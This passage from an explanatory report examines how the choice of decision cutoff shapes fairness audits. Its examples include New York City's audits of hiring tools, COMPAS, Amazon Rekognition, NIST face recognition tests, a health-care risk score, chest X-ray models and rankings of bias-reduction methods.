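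A wrong calculation at the median could therefore go unnoticed even in an audit the city had reviewed. The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to review audits more thoroughly and to consult the city's technology office. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources.

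Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the department more money and staff, and it has a new division for research and data analysis. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement under Sam Levine, who became commissioner this year after running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

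The city is also gathering evidence for further rules. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city is working on a more concrete strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers. Stricter enforcement would probably lead more employers to publish a ratio calculated at the median, but that ratio wouldn't be a better guide to whom they hire unless the city also changed the calculation.

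### The four-fifths rule after 2026

Since the city set no passing threshold, readers usually use the four-fifths rule, as Filippi and colleagues did. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted together in 1978. In its rules, the city describes its calculations as consistent with the section of the guidelines that contains the four-fifths rule.

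The EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind only the parts of the guidelines that interpret the law, including the test for adverse impact. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that a separate proposal would end the duty to keep records and still has to go through public comment. The EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December 2026, so the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, remain in effect.

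Rescission would have a limited effect because liability for disparate impact comes from Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination. Ogletree Deakins points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce the statute. Employers would, however, lose an official method for showing that a test with unequal results is justified. New York City's rules define the impact ratio themselves, so auditors would still calculate it. They would also keep using 0.8 out of habit, though it would have less authority.

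The median ratio would also be less useful in a lawsuit if courts adopted the reading of Title VII in the Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion. Under that reading, as summarized by the Justice Department, people who bring a claim must show that a specific hiring practice directly caused the unequal outcome. If an employer interviews only the top-scoring 5%, a ratio at the median shows how the tool scores people but not how the employer's use of the tool affected them.

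A less prominent federal proposal could affect the city's audits more directly. The city's rules take their racial, ethnic and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger companies report the makeup of their workforce each year. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the requirement to file it, and accepted comments until August 24. If the requirement ends, the city's definition will refer to a form that no longer exists, and the department may have to write its own list of groups before auditors can be sure which groups' scoring rates to compare.

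## Disputed audits of risk scores, face recognition and medical models

New York City tells auditors which cutoff to use, but most auditors have to choose their own, and a company that dislikes the result can object to the choice. Companies did this after two of the best-known audits of deployed systems, of a criminal risk score and a face recognition service. In medicine, a study of a health-care score reached a conclusion that held at every relevant cutoff, while a study of chest X-ray models led to a dispute over what a gap at a single cutoff means.

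### COMPAS

COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica audited the tool in Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly used it to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters matched scores to criminal records and checked who was arrested for a new crime within two years.

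ProPublica compared COMPAS error rates for 7,214 defendants, counting medium and high scores (5 or more) as predictions of reoffending. Among people who didn't reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had scores of 5 or more. Among those who reoffended, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had scores of 4 or less.

The reporters justified this cutoff by citing Northpointe's user guide, in which the company says that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. That is a better reason than convenience, but it doesn't show that judges in Broward County treated a 5 differently from a 4.

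In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp accused ProPublica of forcing the three risk categories of COMPAS into two. ProPublica's figures show that grouping scores loses information, since COMPAS ranked pairs of defendants correctly 66.4% of the time with its ten scores and 63.6% with the three categories. Flores and colleagues argued that auditors who have to reduce three categories to two should run the analysis twice, counting medium scores as high and then as low. ProPublica had tried counting them as low, but reported only the resulting false positive rates, which were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Flores and colleagues published the full results for a slightly different sample of 5,278 people.

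| Scores counted as high risk | False positive rate, Black and white | False negative rate, Black and white | Share of flagged people rearrested, Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 42% and 22% | 28% and 50% | 65% and 59% |
| 8 to 10 | 14% and 5% | 62% and 80% | 75% and 73% |

They wrote that the two cutoffs together give "a somewhat different pattern of results and conclusions", but their own numbers hardly support this. At both cutoffs, Black defendants have more false positives and white defendants more false negatives. Moving to the stricter cutoff raises the ratio of Black defendants' false positive rate to white defendants' from 1.9 to 2.9 and shrinks the difference from 20 percentage points to 9, as usually happens when a cutoff moves toward the top of the scale.

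Scanlan's method, which estimates the gap in scores between groups from their rates, makes it clearer that this gap barely changes with the cutoff. Among people who weren't rearrested, the gap between Black and white defendants is 0.58 standard deviations at the lower cutoff and 0.59 at the higher one. Among those who were, it is 0.56 and 0.55. The disparity therefore isn't a product of the cutoff, though the cutoff affects how large it looks.

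A more serious objection concerns the choice of measure. Northpointe argued that its tool was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both races. ProPublica agreed in its reply that about 60% of the people classified as higher risk went on to commit new crimes, regardless of race, but stressed that the tool's mistakes still affected the two groups very differently. Flores and colleagues sided with Northpointe, having found almost equal AUCs (0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants) and similar rearrest rates within each risk category.

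| Category | Black defendants rearrested | White defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Both sides calculated correctly. In this sample, 52% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. When those rates differ, a score that corresponds to the same chance of rearrest in both groups will usually produce unequal error rates (the problem of infra-marginality). Changing the cutoff can't settle which measure matters more.

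Flores and colleagues also complained that Northpointe had designed these scores for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. This criticism applies more to Broward County than to ProPublica, since an audit of a deployed system should cover how people use it.

ProPublica's regression is easier to fault. The reporters found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for sex, age, prior crimes, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. But they grouped ages into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), although age was the strongest predictor of a higher score. If Black defendants tended to be younger within each band, age explains some of the 45% difference. Flores and colleagues kept age in years and used the full ten-point score to predict rearrest. Once they included the score,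 race had no significant effect on rearrest, whereas ProPublica had tested whether race predicted the score itself.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* concedes one small error in the analysis of violent crime. Time intervals overlapped for four of 10,985 defendants, which ProPublica said would not change its results. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later identified a larger error. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of records only if they hadn't reoffended, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

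The mistake hardly affects ProPublica's main finding, because a false positive rate counts only people who didn't reoffend, and adding more reoffenders with similar scores doesn't change the false negative rate much. It does affect the measure Northpointe preferred, which is the share of people with medium or high scores who reoffended. If the error rates stay as ProPublica reported them and the reoffending rate is 36.2%, that share falls from 61% to about 52%.

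### Amazon Rekognition

COMPAS has only ten possible scores, and its disparity remained at both proposed cutoffs. Users of face recognition services can set the cutoff almost anywhere, and a high enough cutoff can eliminate every error in a small test.

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon was selling to police. Snow (2018) describes the test in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and searched it for the face of every member of Congress, using Rekognition's default settings. The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of color, who made up 20% of Congress.

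These percentages imply 11 false matches among about 107 members of color and 17 among the other 428, or rates of about 10% and 4%. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so the disparity at this cutoff is probably real, although the ratio between the two rates is very uncertain.

Amazon objected to the cutoff. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Wood (2018) called the default of 80% confidence good for a broad set of general uses but recommended 99% for police work. But the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, showed in a timeline that Amazon's advice had been inconsistent. The table combines POGO's *About-Face* with the two tests.

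| Minimum confidence | Who used or recommended it | False matches reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | A police client in Washington County, Oregon | Not reported |
| 80% | Amazon's default, used by the ACLU | 28 |
| 85% | An Amazon blog post written with a police client | Not reported |
| 95% | An Amazon spokesperson, replying to the ACLU | Not reported |
| 99% | Amazon's blog, the same day | 0 in Amazon's own test |

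In a statement, the ACLU answered that Rekognition had one default setting for everyone and that Amazon made no effort to ask customers what they were using it for. Amazon's website also showed an 80% setting in an example of verifying people's identities by their faces. The ACLU asked why Amazon was highlighting that setting if it was too low to identify anyone reliably.

The reply is a good argument about the product's safety, because many customers never change a default. But neither side's cutoff matches what police in Washington County did. Their system showed the five most similar faces for every search, however low the confidence. If the person wasn't in the database, all five faces were wrong and officers had to reject every one. Amazon had helped design this use of the software. When the news site Gizmodo reported it, the company defended it on the grounds that humans reviewed every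 lead, then returned to recommending a 99% cutoff.

Amazon's own test supports its claim that a higher cutoff prevents most false matches. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), the company found no misidentifications, even with a database 30 times as large as the ACLU's. The ACLU did not respond when the publication asked whether it would repeat its test with a higher cutoff. But finding no false matches in 535 searches is compatible with an actual false-match rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean dozens of errors in 10,000 searches. Amazon's announcement also did not say how many genuine matches the software missed at the 99% cutoff, and a high enough cutoff can always eliminate false matches by rejecting genuine ones too.

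A result of zero false matches also does not show that the racial disparity was gone, because there are no errors to compare between groups. Measuring a disparity among very rare errors requires a far larger test.

### False match rates at one fixed cutoff

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs such tests, and in 2019 it found that most face recognition algorithms performed differently for different demographic groups. For *FRTE Demographics*, whose table dates from March 2025, NIST compared high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It set one cutoff for each algorithm so that the algorithm's overall false match rate was 3 in 100,000, and then calculated the rate in each group.

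Better photographs don't remove the differences in false matches. They arise because an algorithm can give systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of people from one group, for instance if its developers trained it on too few photos of that group. (Poor lighting and badly placed cameras mostly cause the opposite error, a failure to recognize the same person twice.)

The ACLU's test searched a database, a task NIST also measures. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers searches of about 350,000 people's photos from border crossings. Every search uses the same cutoff, because a working system usually can't adjust it to the person in the photo. In one highlighted result, false matches were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. In another, they were about 19 times as common for West African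 women. In a third, the rates were at most three times that of Eastern European women, which shows that such large gaps aren't inevitable.

The size of each gap also depends on who is in the database, which contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. An East Asian woman therefore had many more people to be confused with than an Eastern European woman, and a West African woman had fewer. If nearly all false matches are between people of the same group, the 200-fold gap shrinks to about 60-fold per comparison, while the 19-fold gap grows to about 50-fold. NIST warns that rates from one database don't carry over to others.

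A stricter cutoff can widen the relative gap in false match rates between groups, as it can with selection rates. Suppose similarity scores for pairs of different people follow a normal distribution and are half a standard deviation higher in one group. If 5% of pairs in the lower-scoring group exceed the cutoff, false matches are 2.5 times as common in the higher-scoring group. If only 3 in 100,000 exceed it, they are about 7 times as common. Far fewer people suffer a false match at the stricter cutoff, so Amazon's advice was sound, but those who do are more likely to come from the higher-scoring group.

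A confidence of 99% also doesn't mean a 99% chance that two photos show the same person. NIST says similarity scores can't be read as probabilities, and that each developer uses its own scale, which often changes between versions of an algorithm. A police department that kept the same cutoff after a software update could therefore change its error rates without knowing it.

### A health-care score that underestimated illness

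In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that had a real decision cutoff. A large academic hospital used the score to choose patients for a program of extra care. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the program, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

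An auditor who compared only selection rates at the 97th percentile would have wrongly concluded that the hospital's system disadvantaged white patients. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cutoff, so the system selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. The impact ratio for white patients was about 0.63, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

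The researchers instead compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Black patients were also sicker and needed more care than white patients with equal scores across the rest of the range, so the finding doesn't depend on where the hospital set its cutoff.

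This happened because the score predicted medical costs, and the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. The score predicted costs about equally well for both races, so an auditor who checked it against costs would have found little wrong.

The researchers used the cutoff only to estimate how much the bias mattered. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The exact figure depends on the cutoff and on counting every chronic condition equally, but the share rose at every cutoff above the median.

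Optum, which sold the score, replied that such tools should never replace a doctor's knowledge of the patient. That defense depends on doctors correcting the score's errors, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that they corrected only a small part of the bias. Before the study came out, the company had repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients would have had. When the researchers and the company changed the score to predict health as well as cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

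Flores and colleagues had also compared people with equal scores, and they found no bias in COMPAS. This comparison doesn't require a cutoff, but it is unreliable if the outcome is measured badly. Health-care costs understated how ill Black patients were, and arrest records can be biased too. Researchers could check the health-care score against diagnoses and blood tests, but there is no equally good record of crimes that didn't lead to an arrest.

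### Chest X-rays and the shift along a ROC curve

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections totaling more than 700,000 chest X-rays and measured how often the models labeled ill patients as healthy. The models made this error more often for female patients, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients insured through Medicaid, the US program for people with low incomes.

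The researchers used one cutoff for all groups, chosen to maximize the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive results that are correct. Groups with more missed illnesses tended to have fewer false alarms. The researchers took this as evidence that the models were biased toward labeling patients in those groups healthy, since a model that was merely noisier for some groups should make more errors of both kinds for them.

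Ben Glocker, a specialist in medical imaging, and colleagues interpreted this kind of pattern differently. If a model's scores are lower for everyone in a group, healthy and ill alike, a shared cutoff will miss more illness in that group and raise fewer false alarms. The model may still separate ill from healthy patients equally well in every group. If so, the groups lie at different points on the same ROC curve, and the gap in error rates at one cutoff doesn't show that the model is less accurate for any group.

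An invented example shows why the miss rate alone can't distinguish the two explanations. A model scores each patient for illness, and the hospital investigates everyone above 0.75. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Group | Average score, healthy and ill | False positive rate | False negative rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 0 and 1.5 | 23% | 23% | 0.86 |
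| Lower scores throughout | −0.3 and 1.2 | 15% | 33% | 0.86 |
| Worse separation | 0 and 1.2 | 23% | 33% | 0.80 |

The model misses a third of the ill patients in both of the lower rows. If everyone in the group scores 0.3 lower, a cutoff of 0.45 for that group brings both error rates back to 23%. If the model instead separates the group's ill and healthy patients less well, the same cutoff reduces missed illness to 23% but raises false alarms to 33%. In that case, no cutoff can make the model as accurate for the group as it is for the reference group.

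COMPAS is a real example of a shift in scores between groups. At a cutoff of 5, it flagged 42% of the Black defendants who weren't rearrested and 72% of those who were. For white defendants, the figures were 22% and 50%. A cutoff of 8 gives 14% and 38% for Black defendants, and 5% and 20% for white defendants. All four points lie close to a single ROC curve with an AUC of about 0.7. The points for Black defendants are farther along it at each cutoff, which fits the nearly equal AUCs that Flores and colleagues found.

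To tell whether a gap between groups comes from a shift in scores or from a model that is worse for one group, an auditor can plot an ROC curve for each group and mark the point that the shared cutoff produces. If the curves coincide and only the points differ, the model separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups. If one curve lies below the other, the model is worse for that group over at least part of the range. The auditor can also give each group its own cutoff so that the false positive rates match, and then compare the false negative rates. Any gap that remains can't come from a shift. Small groups need confidence intervals around their curves, because two samples from identical populations rarely produce the same curve.

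A model can separate healthy from ill patients less well in one group even when the two error rates move in opposite directions. This would happen if the group's healthy patients had an average score of −0.3 and its ill patients 0.9. The model would then have a lower false alarm rate (15%) and a much higher miss rate (44%) than in the reference group. Two groups can also have equal AUCs but different ROC curves, since curves can cross and still enclose the same area. A lower curve may reflect the patients instead of the model, for example if one group's ill patients have milder disease that is harder to see on an X-ray.

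All of these comparisons depend on the labels being right. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, pointed out that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each collection of X-rays at random into training and test data. If doctors had overlooked illness in one group, the training and test labels would contain the same bias, and the test would count some of the model's misses as correct answers.

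Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, then tested how much of the disparity came from differences between the groups of patients. They found the same pattern of shifted true and false positive rates. When they resampled the test data to make the groups more alike in disease prevalence and in characteristics such as age, the disparity shrank but did not disappear, so these differences explain some of the original finding but not all of it.

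If a hospital uses one cutoff for everyone, a pure shift in scores can still harm patients, because ill patients in the group with lower scores are more likely to go home untreated even when the groups' ROC curves are equal. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues correctly described what their models would do at the cutoff they chose, but they hadn't shown the stronger claim that the models were less able to recognize disease in under-served patients.

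The distinction matters most when choosing a fix. A hospital willing to treat patients differently by race or insurance can correct a shift in one group's scores by adjusting them or by using a different cutoff for each group. A model that is worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in one group needs better data or training. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared nine methods for making such models fairer and found that the ones that equalized performance between groups did so by making it worse for every group.

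## Whether fairness rankings survive a change of cutoff

Many people read audits to choose between models, or between methods of making a model fairer. A hospital deciding which of two X-ray models to buy may only need to know which has the smaller disparity. If the same model had the smaller disparity at every cutoff, an arbitrary cutoff would do the hospital little harm.

### Size, verdict and order

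Moving the cutoff can change the size of a gap, the verdict on a tool, or the ranking of two tools. Suppose an employer is choosing between two hiring tools that score two equally large groups, with normally distributed scores within each group. Tool X gives both groups the same spread of scores, but their averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. Tool Y gives both groups the same average, but one group's standard deviation is 1.4 times the other's.

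| Share of applicants selected | Impact ratio, X | Impact ratio, Y | Fairer tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 1.00 | Y |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.75 | X |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.46 | X |

When the employer goes from selecting half of the applicants to selecting a quarter, both ratios fall, both tools go from passing the four-fifths rule to failing it, and X overtakes Y. Going from a quarter to a tenth changes only the size of the gaps.

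If both tools give the two groups equal spreads, the tool with the larger difference in averages has the lower impact ratio at every selection rate, so the order can't change this way. But an auditor who applies the same cutoff to both tools may be comparing them at different selection rates. Suppose a third tool, Z, is like X except that its difference in averages is 0.3 standard deviations, and a cutoff of 50 selects a tenth of applicants with X and half with Z. The impact ratios are 0.70 for X and 0.79 for Z, so Z looks fairer, although X would be fairer at any selection rate used for both.

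### Studies that move the cutoff

In Alsayed's face recognition test, the false positive gap shrank as the cutoff rose. The test doesn't define how small a gap must be to pass, so it shows only that the size of a gap can change. The paper's summary table describes the false negative gap as low and stable, which contradicts the text, where the gap approaches one at high cutoffs. A gap of one would mean that the model recognized everybody in one group and nobody in another, which is hard to believe when the groups are based on the first letters of names.

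Alsayed also tested a second model, ArcFace, but compared it with FaceNet only on a Fairness Disagreement Index. The index measures how much assessments of the same groups differ when based on accuracy, false positive rates or false negative rates, with zero meaning perfect agreement. It ranged from 1.10 to 1.14 for FaceNet at cutoffs from 0.20 to 0.28, and from 0.99 to 1.05 for ArcFace. Alsayed takes this as evidence that the measures conflict whatever the cutoff.

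Much of that conflict may be an artifact of the published formula, which doesn't reverse accuracy before comparing it with error rates, even though high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad. At a cutoff of 0.50, all three measures rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst, yet the formula gives 0.91 as written and 0.02 once accuracy is reversed.

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) comes closer to testing whether fairness rankings hold when the cutoff changes. It plots several fairness measures at different cutoffs for a model that predicts income from Adult, a standard set of US census records. Some of the gaps between groups fluctuated considerably, especially at middling cutoffs. After reweighing, which gives some training records more weight to balance groups and outcomes, most measures stayed closer to equality across the range, and the model was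 about as accurate as before. The reweighed model therefore usually remained fairer than the original as the cutoff changed. This is one model on one data set, and improving on an untreated model is easier than beating a rival method.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a larger test. It introduces SAFER, a training method that mainly penalizes disparities too large to be chance. The researchers retrained models with SAFER at nine cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9 on three data sets, with five runs at each cutoff. They compared each model with an ordinary one at the same cutoff, using the part of the gap in true positive rates that chance can't explain, averaged over many subgroups. On Adult, SAFER reduced this measure at all nine cutoffs, though the reduction at 0.3 was only 0.001, far smaller than the variation between runs. German Credit, a small set of loan records, had almost no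 disparity to reduce. The reductions were largest on COMPAS.

| Cutoff | Reduction in disparity on COMPAS | SAFER's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 50.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.089 | 50.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.131 | 53.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.084 | 63.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.069 | 53.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.078 | 51.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.051 | 50.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 50.2% |

The researchers set aside the most extreme cutoffs and conclude that the benefit persists at the useful ones. The accuracy figures make that conclusion doubtful for COMPAS. A model that gives everyone the same label has no disparity, and it is right half the time because half of the defendants in this version of the data reoffended. At every cutoff except 0.5, SAFER's accuracy was within four percentage points of that model's. The fairness ranking held, in that SAFER was never less fair than the ordinary model, but mostly because SAFER had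 nearly stopped distinguishing between defendants.

The paper compares SAFER with rival methods only at a cutoff of 0.5, so it can't show whether SAFER's lead would hold at other cutoffs. The comparison also required methods to reduce the disparity by at least half, then ranked those that qualified by how well their probabilities predicted outcomes. On a set of Taiwanese credit records, adversarial debiasing reduced the disparity by about 47% and was disqualified, although it predicted outcomes better than four of the six methods that qualified. On COMPAS, a method qualified even though the published figures put its reduction at 49%.

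Rankings by other measures can change less with the cutoff. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, a 2026 study of hiring models, the model whose yes-or-no labels changed most often between runs was the same at all 91 cutoffs, though some lower-ranked models swapped places.

A cutoff can also define the outcome that a model learns to predict. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022), models predicted whether a US taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200. More flexible models were more accurate than simple ones, but they shifted tax audits from high-income to middle-income people. The researchers report that their findings held when they replaced $200 with other amounts.

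However, when Black and colleagues trained models to predict the amount of the understatement instead, audits shifted substantially toward high earners and raised more revenue. Removing the cutoff changed which approach looked best, even though moving it had not. Testing only other cutoffs would miss this, because every yes-or-no version treats a small understatement just above the cutoff the same as an enormous one.

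### Comparing methods at different cutoffs

An auditor can get a misleading ranking without moving any cutoff if the methods being compared use different cutoffs. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) compared an ordinary model with four bias-reduction methods on four prediction tasks built from US census surveys. One of the methods, threshold optimization, keeps the trained model but gives each group its own cutoff so that error rates match. The other three change the training data and use the default cutoff.

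Tomar looked for hidden harm, where a method narrowed a gap by race or sex but made things worse for some combination of the two, such as Black women. Threshold optimization seemed to do this in 94% of the cases where it narrowed a gap. On average, accuracy for the worst-off combination fell by 13.3 percentage points.

Much of that loss came from where the cutoffs were. Threshold optimization set its cutoffs to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that a model gets right. The other methods aimed for plain accuracy. These two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. If 20% of a group are positives, a model that labels everyone negative has a plain accuracy of 80% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. A model that gets 75% of the positives and 75% of the negatives right scores 75% on both measures, so it ranks lower on plain accuracy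 but much higher on balanced accuracy.

When Tomar switched to balanced accuracy, the worst-off combination's loss shrank from 13.3 points to 3.2. The rates of hidden harm changed as follows.

| Method | Hidden harm, plain accuracy | Hidden harm, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold optimization | 94.2% | 74.6% |
| Protected-group mixing | 65.4% | 46.8% |
| Feature mixing | 36.2% | 40.5% |
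| Reweighing | 29.6% | 26.0% |
| Baseline (ordinary model, rerun) | 55.0% | 50.2% |

The two mixing methods add training records that blend existing ones. The baseline is how often an ordinary model meets the same criterion for harm when the auditor changes only the random seed and reruns it. It is high partly because a drop of half a point in accuracy counted as harm, and the worst-off combination typically had about 140 people in the test data, so a single extra error lowered its accuracy by 0.7 points.

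The four methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the sizes changed. One verdict also changed, because protected-group mixing went from above its baseline to below it.

Some of the criticisms of threshold optimization still held after the correction. The method did hidden harm far more often than the baseline. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points for the whole population, more than for the worst-off combination, so the method achieved equality largely by making the model worse for everyone. It also changed which combination was worst off in 73% of the cases where balanced accuracy fell, compared with 58% for reruns of the ordinary model.

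But an auditor would have rejected most of these versions, because only 256 of the 15,147 cases kept overall accuracy within one point of the ordinary model's. Among those 256, the rate of hidden harm was 62% when measured by plain accuracy. The confidence interval, 54% to 70%, includes the 55% baseline.

The correction is also incomplete because the other methods still used default cutoffs, which don't maximize balanced accuracy. This gives threshold optimization an advantage on the new measure. If Tomar had moved every method to its own best cutoff, the worst-off combination's loss would probably have exceeded 3.2 points.

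Rankings can be unstable even at a fixed cutoff. When Tomar ran the same audit twice with complete demographic data, using a different seed and therefore a different sample of records each time, the two runs recommended different methods 54% of the time. If a new cutoff changes an audit's recommendation, the auditor should therefore check how often rerunning it at the same cutoff also changes the recommendation.

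### Choosing cutoffs for each group after training

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) had already made a more complete correction to comparisons of fairness methods. Researchers had published hundreds of papers claiming to improve on the simple method of training a model without regard to fairness and then choosing a cutoff for each group that equalizes error rates. Cruz and Hardt found two flaws in these comparisons. The newer methods usually left some gap in error rates between groups, while the simple method had to eliminate it. The methods also started from different models, so a better result could come from the model rather than the fairness method.

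Suppose a new method is 80% accurate and leaves a gap of five points, while the simple method is 78% accurate and leaves none. This comparison doesn't show which method is better, because the simple method might reach 81% if it were also allowed a gap of five points.

To compare methods fairly, Cruz and Hardt first removed each model's fairness constraint by choosing the group cutoffs that made it most accurate, a step they called "unprocessing". They then took the most accurate model and chose new group cutoffs for every size of gap that an auditor might permit. In tests of 11,000 models on six data sets, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every permitted gap, within the margin of error.

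Direct comparisons between pairs of models also showed no rank reversal. The model that was more accurate without a constraint stayed ahead at every permitted gap. Each permitted gap leads to a different set of score cutoffs, so the test covers many cutoffs. However, the result concerns models whose scores are close to the best possible, and theorists have constructed cases where the order does reverse. The data were also all tables of survey answers, not images or text.

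Group-specific cutoffs came out best in Cruz and Hardt's study, but Tomar found them the most harmful of four methods. This is probably mostly because the two studies chose the cutoffs differently. Cruz and Hardt maximized plain accuracy and allowed a gap in error rates between groups, while Tomar maximized balanced accuracy and required equal error rates. Under strict equality, no group can have better error rates than the model can achieve for the group it predicts worst. A ranking of fairness methods can therefore depend both on the score cutoffs and on the auditor's cutoff for how much inequality to permit.

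Group-specific cutoffs may be illegal or impractical even where they are technically best. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* adds that group-specific cutoffs become impractical when an auditor considers hundreds of small subgroups.

### Fairness hacking

A company that knows its fairness ranking depends on the cutoff can choose the cutoff at which its product ranks best. The makers of tools X and Y could each publish an accurate figure on which their own tool is fairer, one by selecting the top tenth of applicants and the other by selecting the top half.

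Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe two kinds of fairness hacking. In intra-metric hacking, an analyst keeps one fairness measure but adds or drops sensitive attributes, such as race or age, until the system looks fair. In inter-metric hacking, the analyst tries several measures and reports only the favorable ones. They demonstrate both on real data. They use the dispute over COMPAS to show how much conclusions about fairness can depend on the choice of measure, but they don't accuse ProPublica or Northpointe of hacking on purpose.

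A third trick would be to choose a convenient cutoff. Readers would find this harder to notice than a missing measure or group, because a single cutoff looks like a technical detail. The company would look for the cutoff at which a real disparity is smallest or falls short of significance, which is the reverse of the search that creates false alarms.

### Multiverse analysis

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) propose a defense borrowed from psychology, called multiverse analysis. Researchers list the choices they could reasonably have made, run the analysis for every combination, and publish all the results. Readers can then see whether a favorable result is typical or rare.

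Simson and colleagues varied nine design choices in models that predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. The choices included the type of model and whether it could use race, and together they gave 61,440 combinations. The fairness measure was the largest gap between any two racial groups in either true positive or false positive rates. Across the combinations, this gap ranged from 0 (perfectly equal) to 1, the largest possible value.

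One of the nine choices was the cutoff, which the researchers set either at 0.5 or so that it labeled the lowest-scoring 10% or 25% of people as uninsured. By itself, the cutoff explained only 8% of the variation in fairness. Another 31% came from its interaction with how the researchers divided the data into training and test sets. The 10% cutoff gave the least fair models when they balanced the two sets by insurance status, but the fairest on average when they divided the data any other way.

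The order clearly reverses, but this is a ranking of cutoffs, not models, and chance may explain much of the reversal. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data. Because the measure takes the largest gap between any two groups, a few people could determine the result, and which people are in the test set depends on how the data is split.

In a second study, Simson and colleagues kept each model and its cutoff fixed and varied only the evaluation. They compared either all racial groups or only the white majority with everyone else, kept or dropped small groups, and tested on everyone or on a subset such as the residents of one city. This gave 28 evaluations per model. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst results were at least 0.9 apart on the scale from 0 to 1. Under the standard evaluation, one model had a gap of 1.00 and another had a gap of 0.64, but the researchers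 could reduce both to exactly 0 by changing the evaluation.

A dishonest analyst could produce results this extreme, but honest auditors would disagree less than these numbers suggest. Two large groups almost never have identical error rates, so a gap of exactly zero probably means the test included very few people or only one group. Some of the choices are also hard to defend, such as dropping minority groups, which Simson and colleagues strongly discourage.

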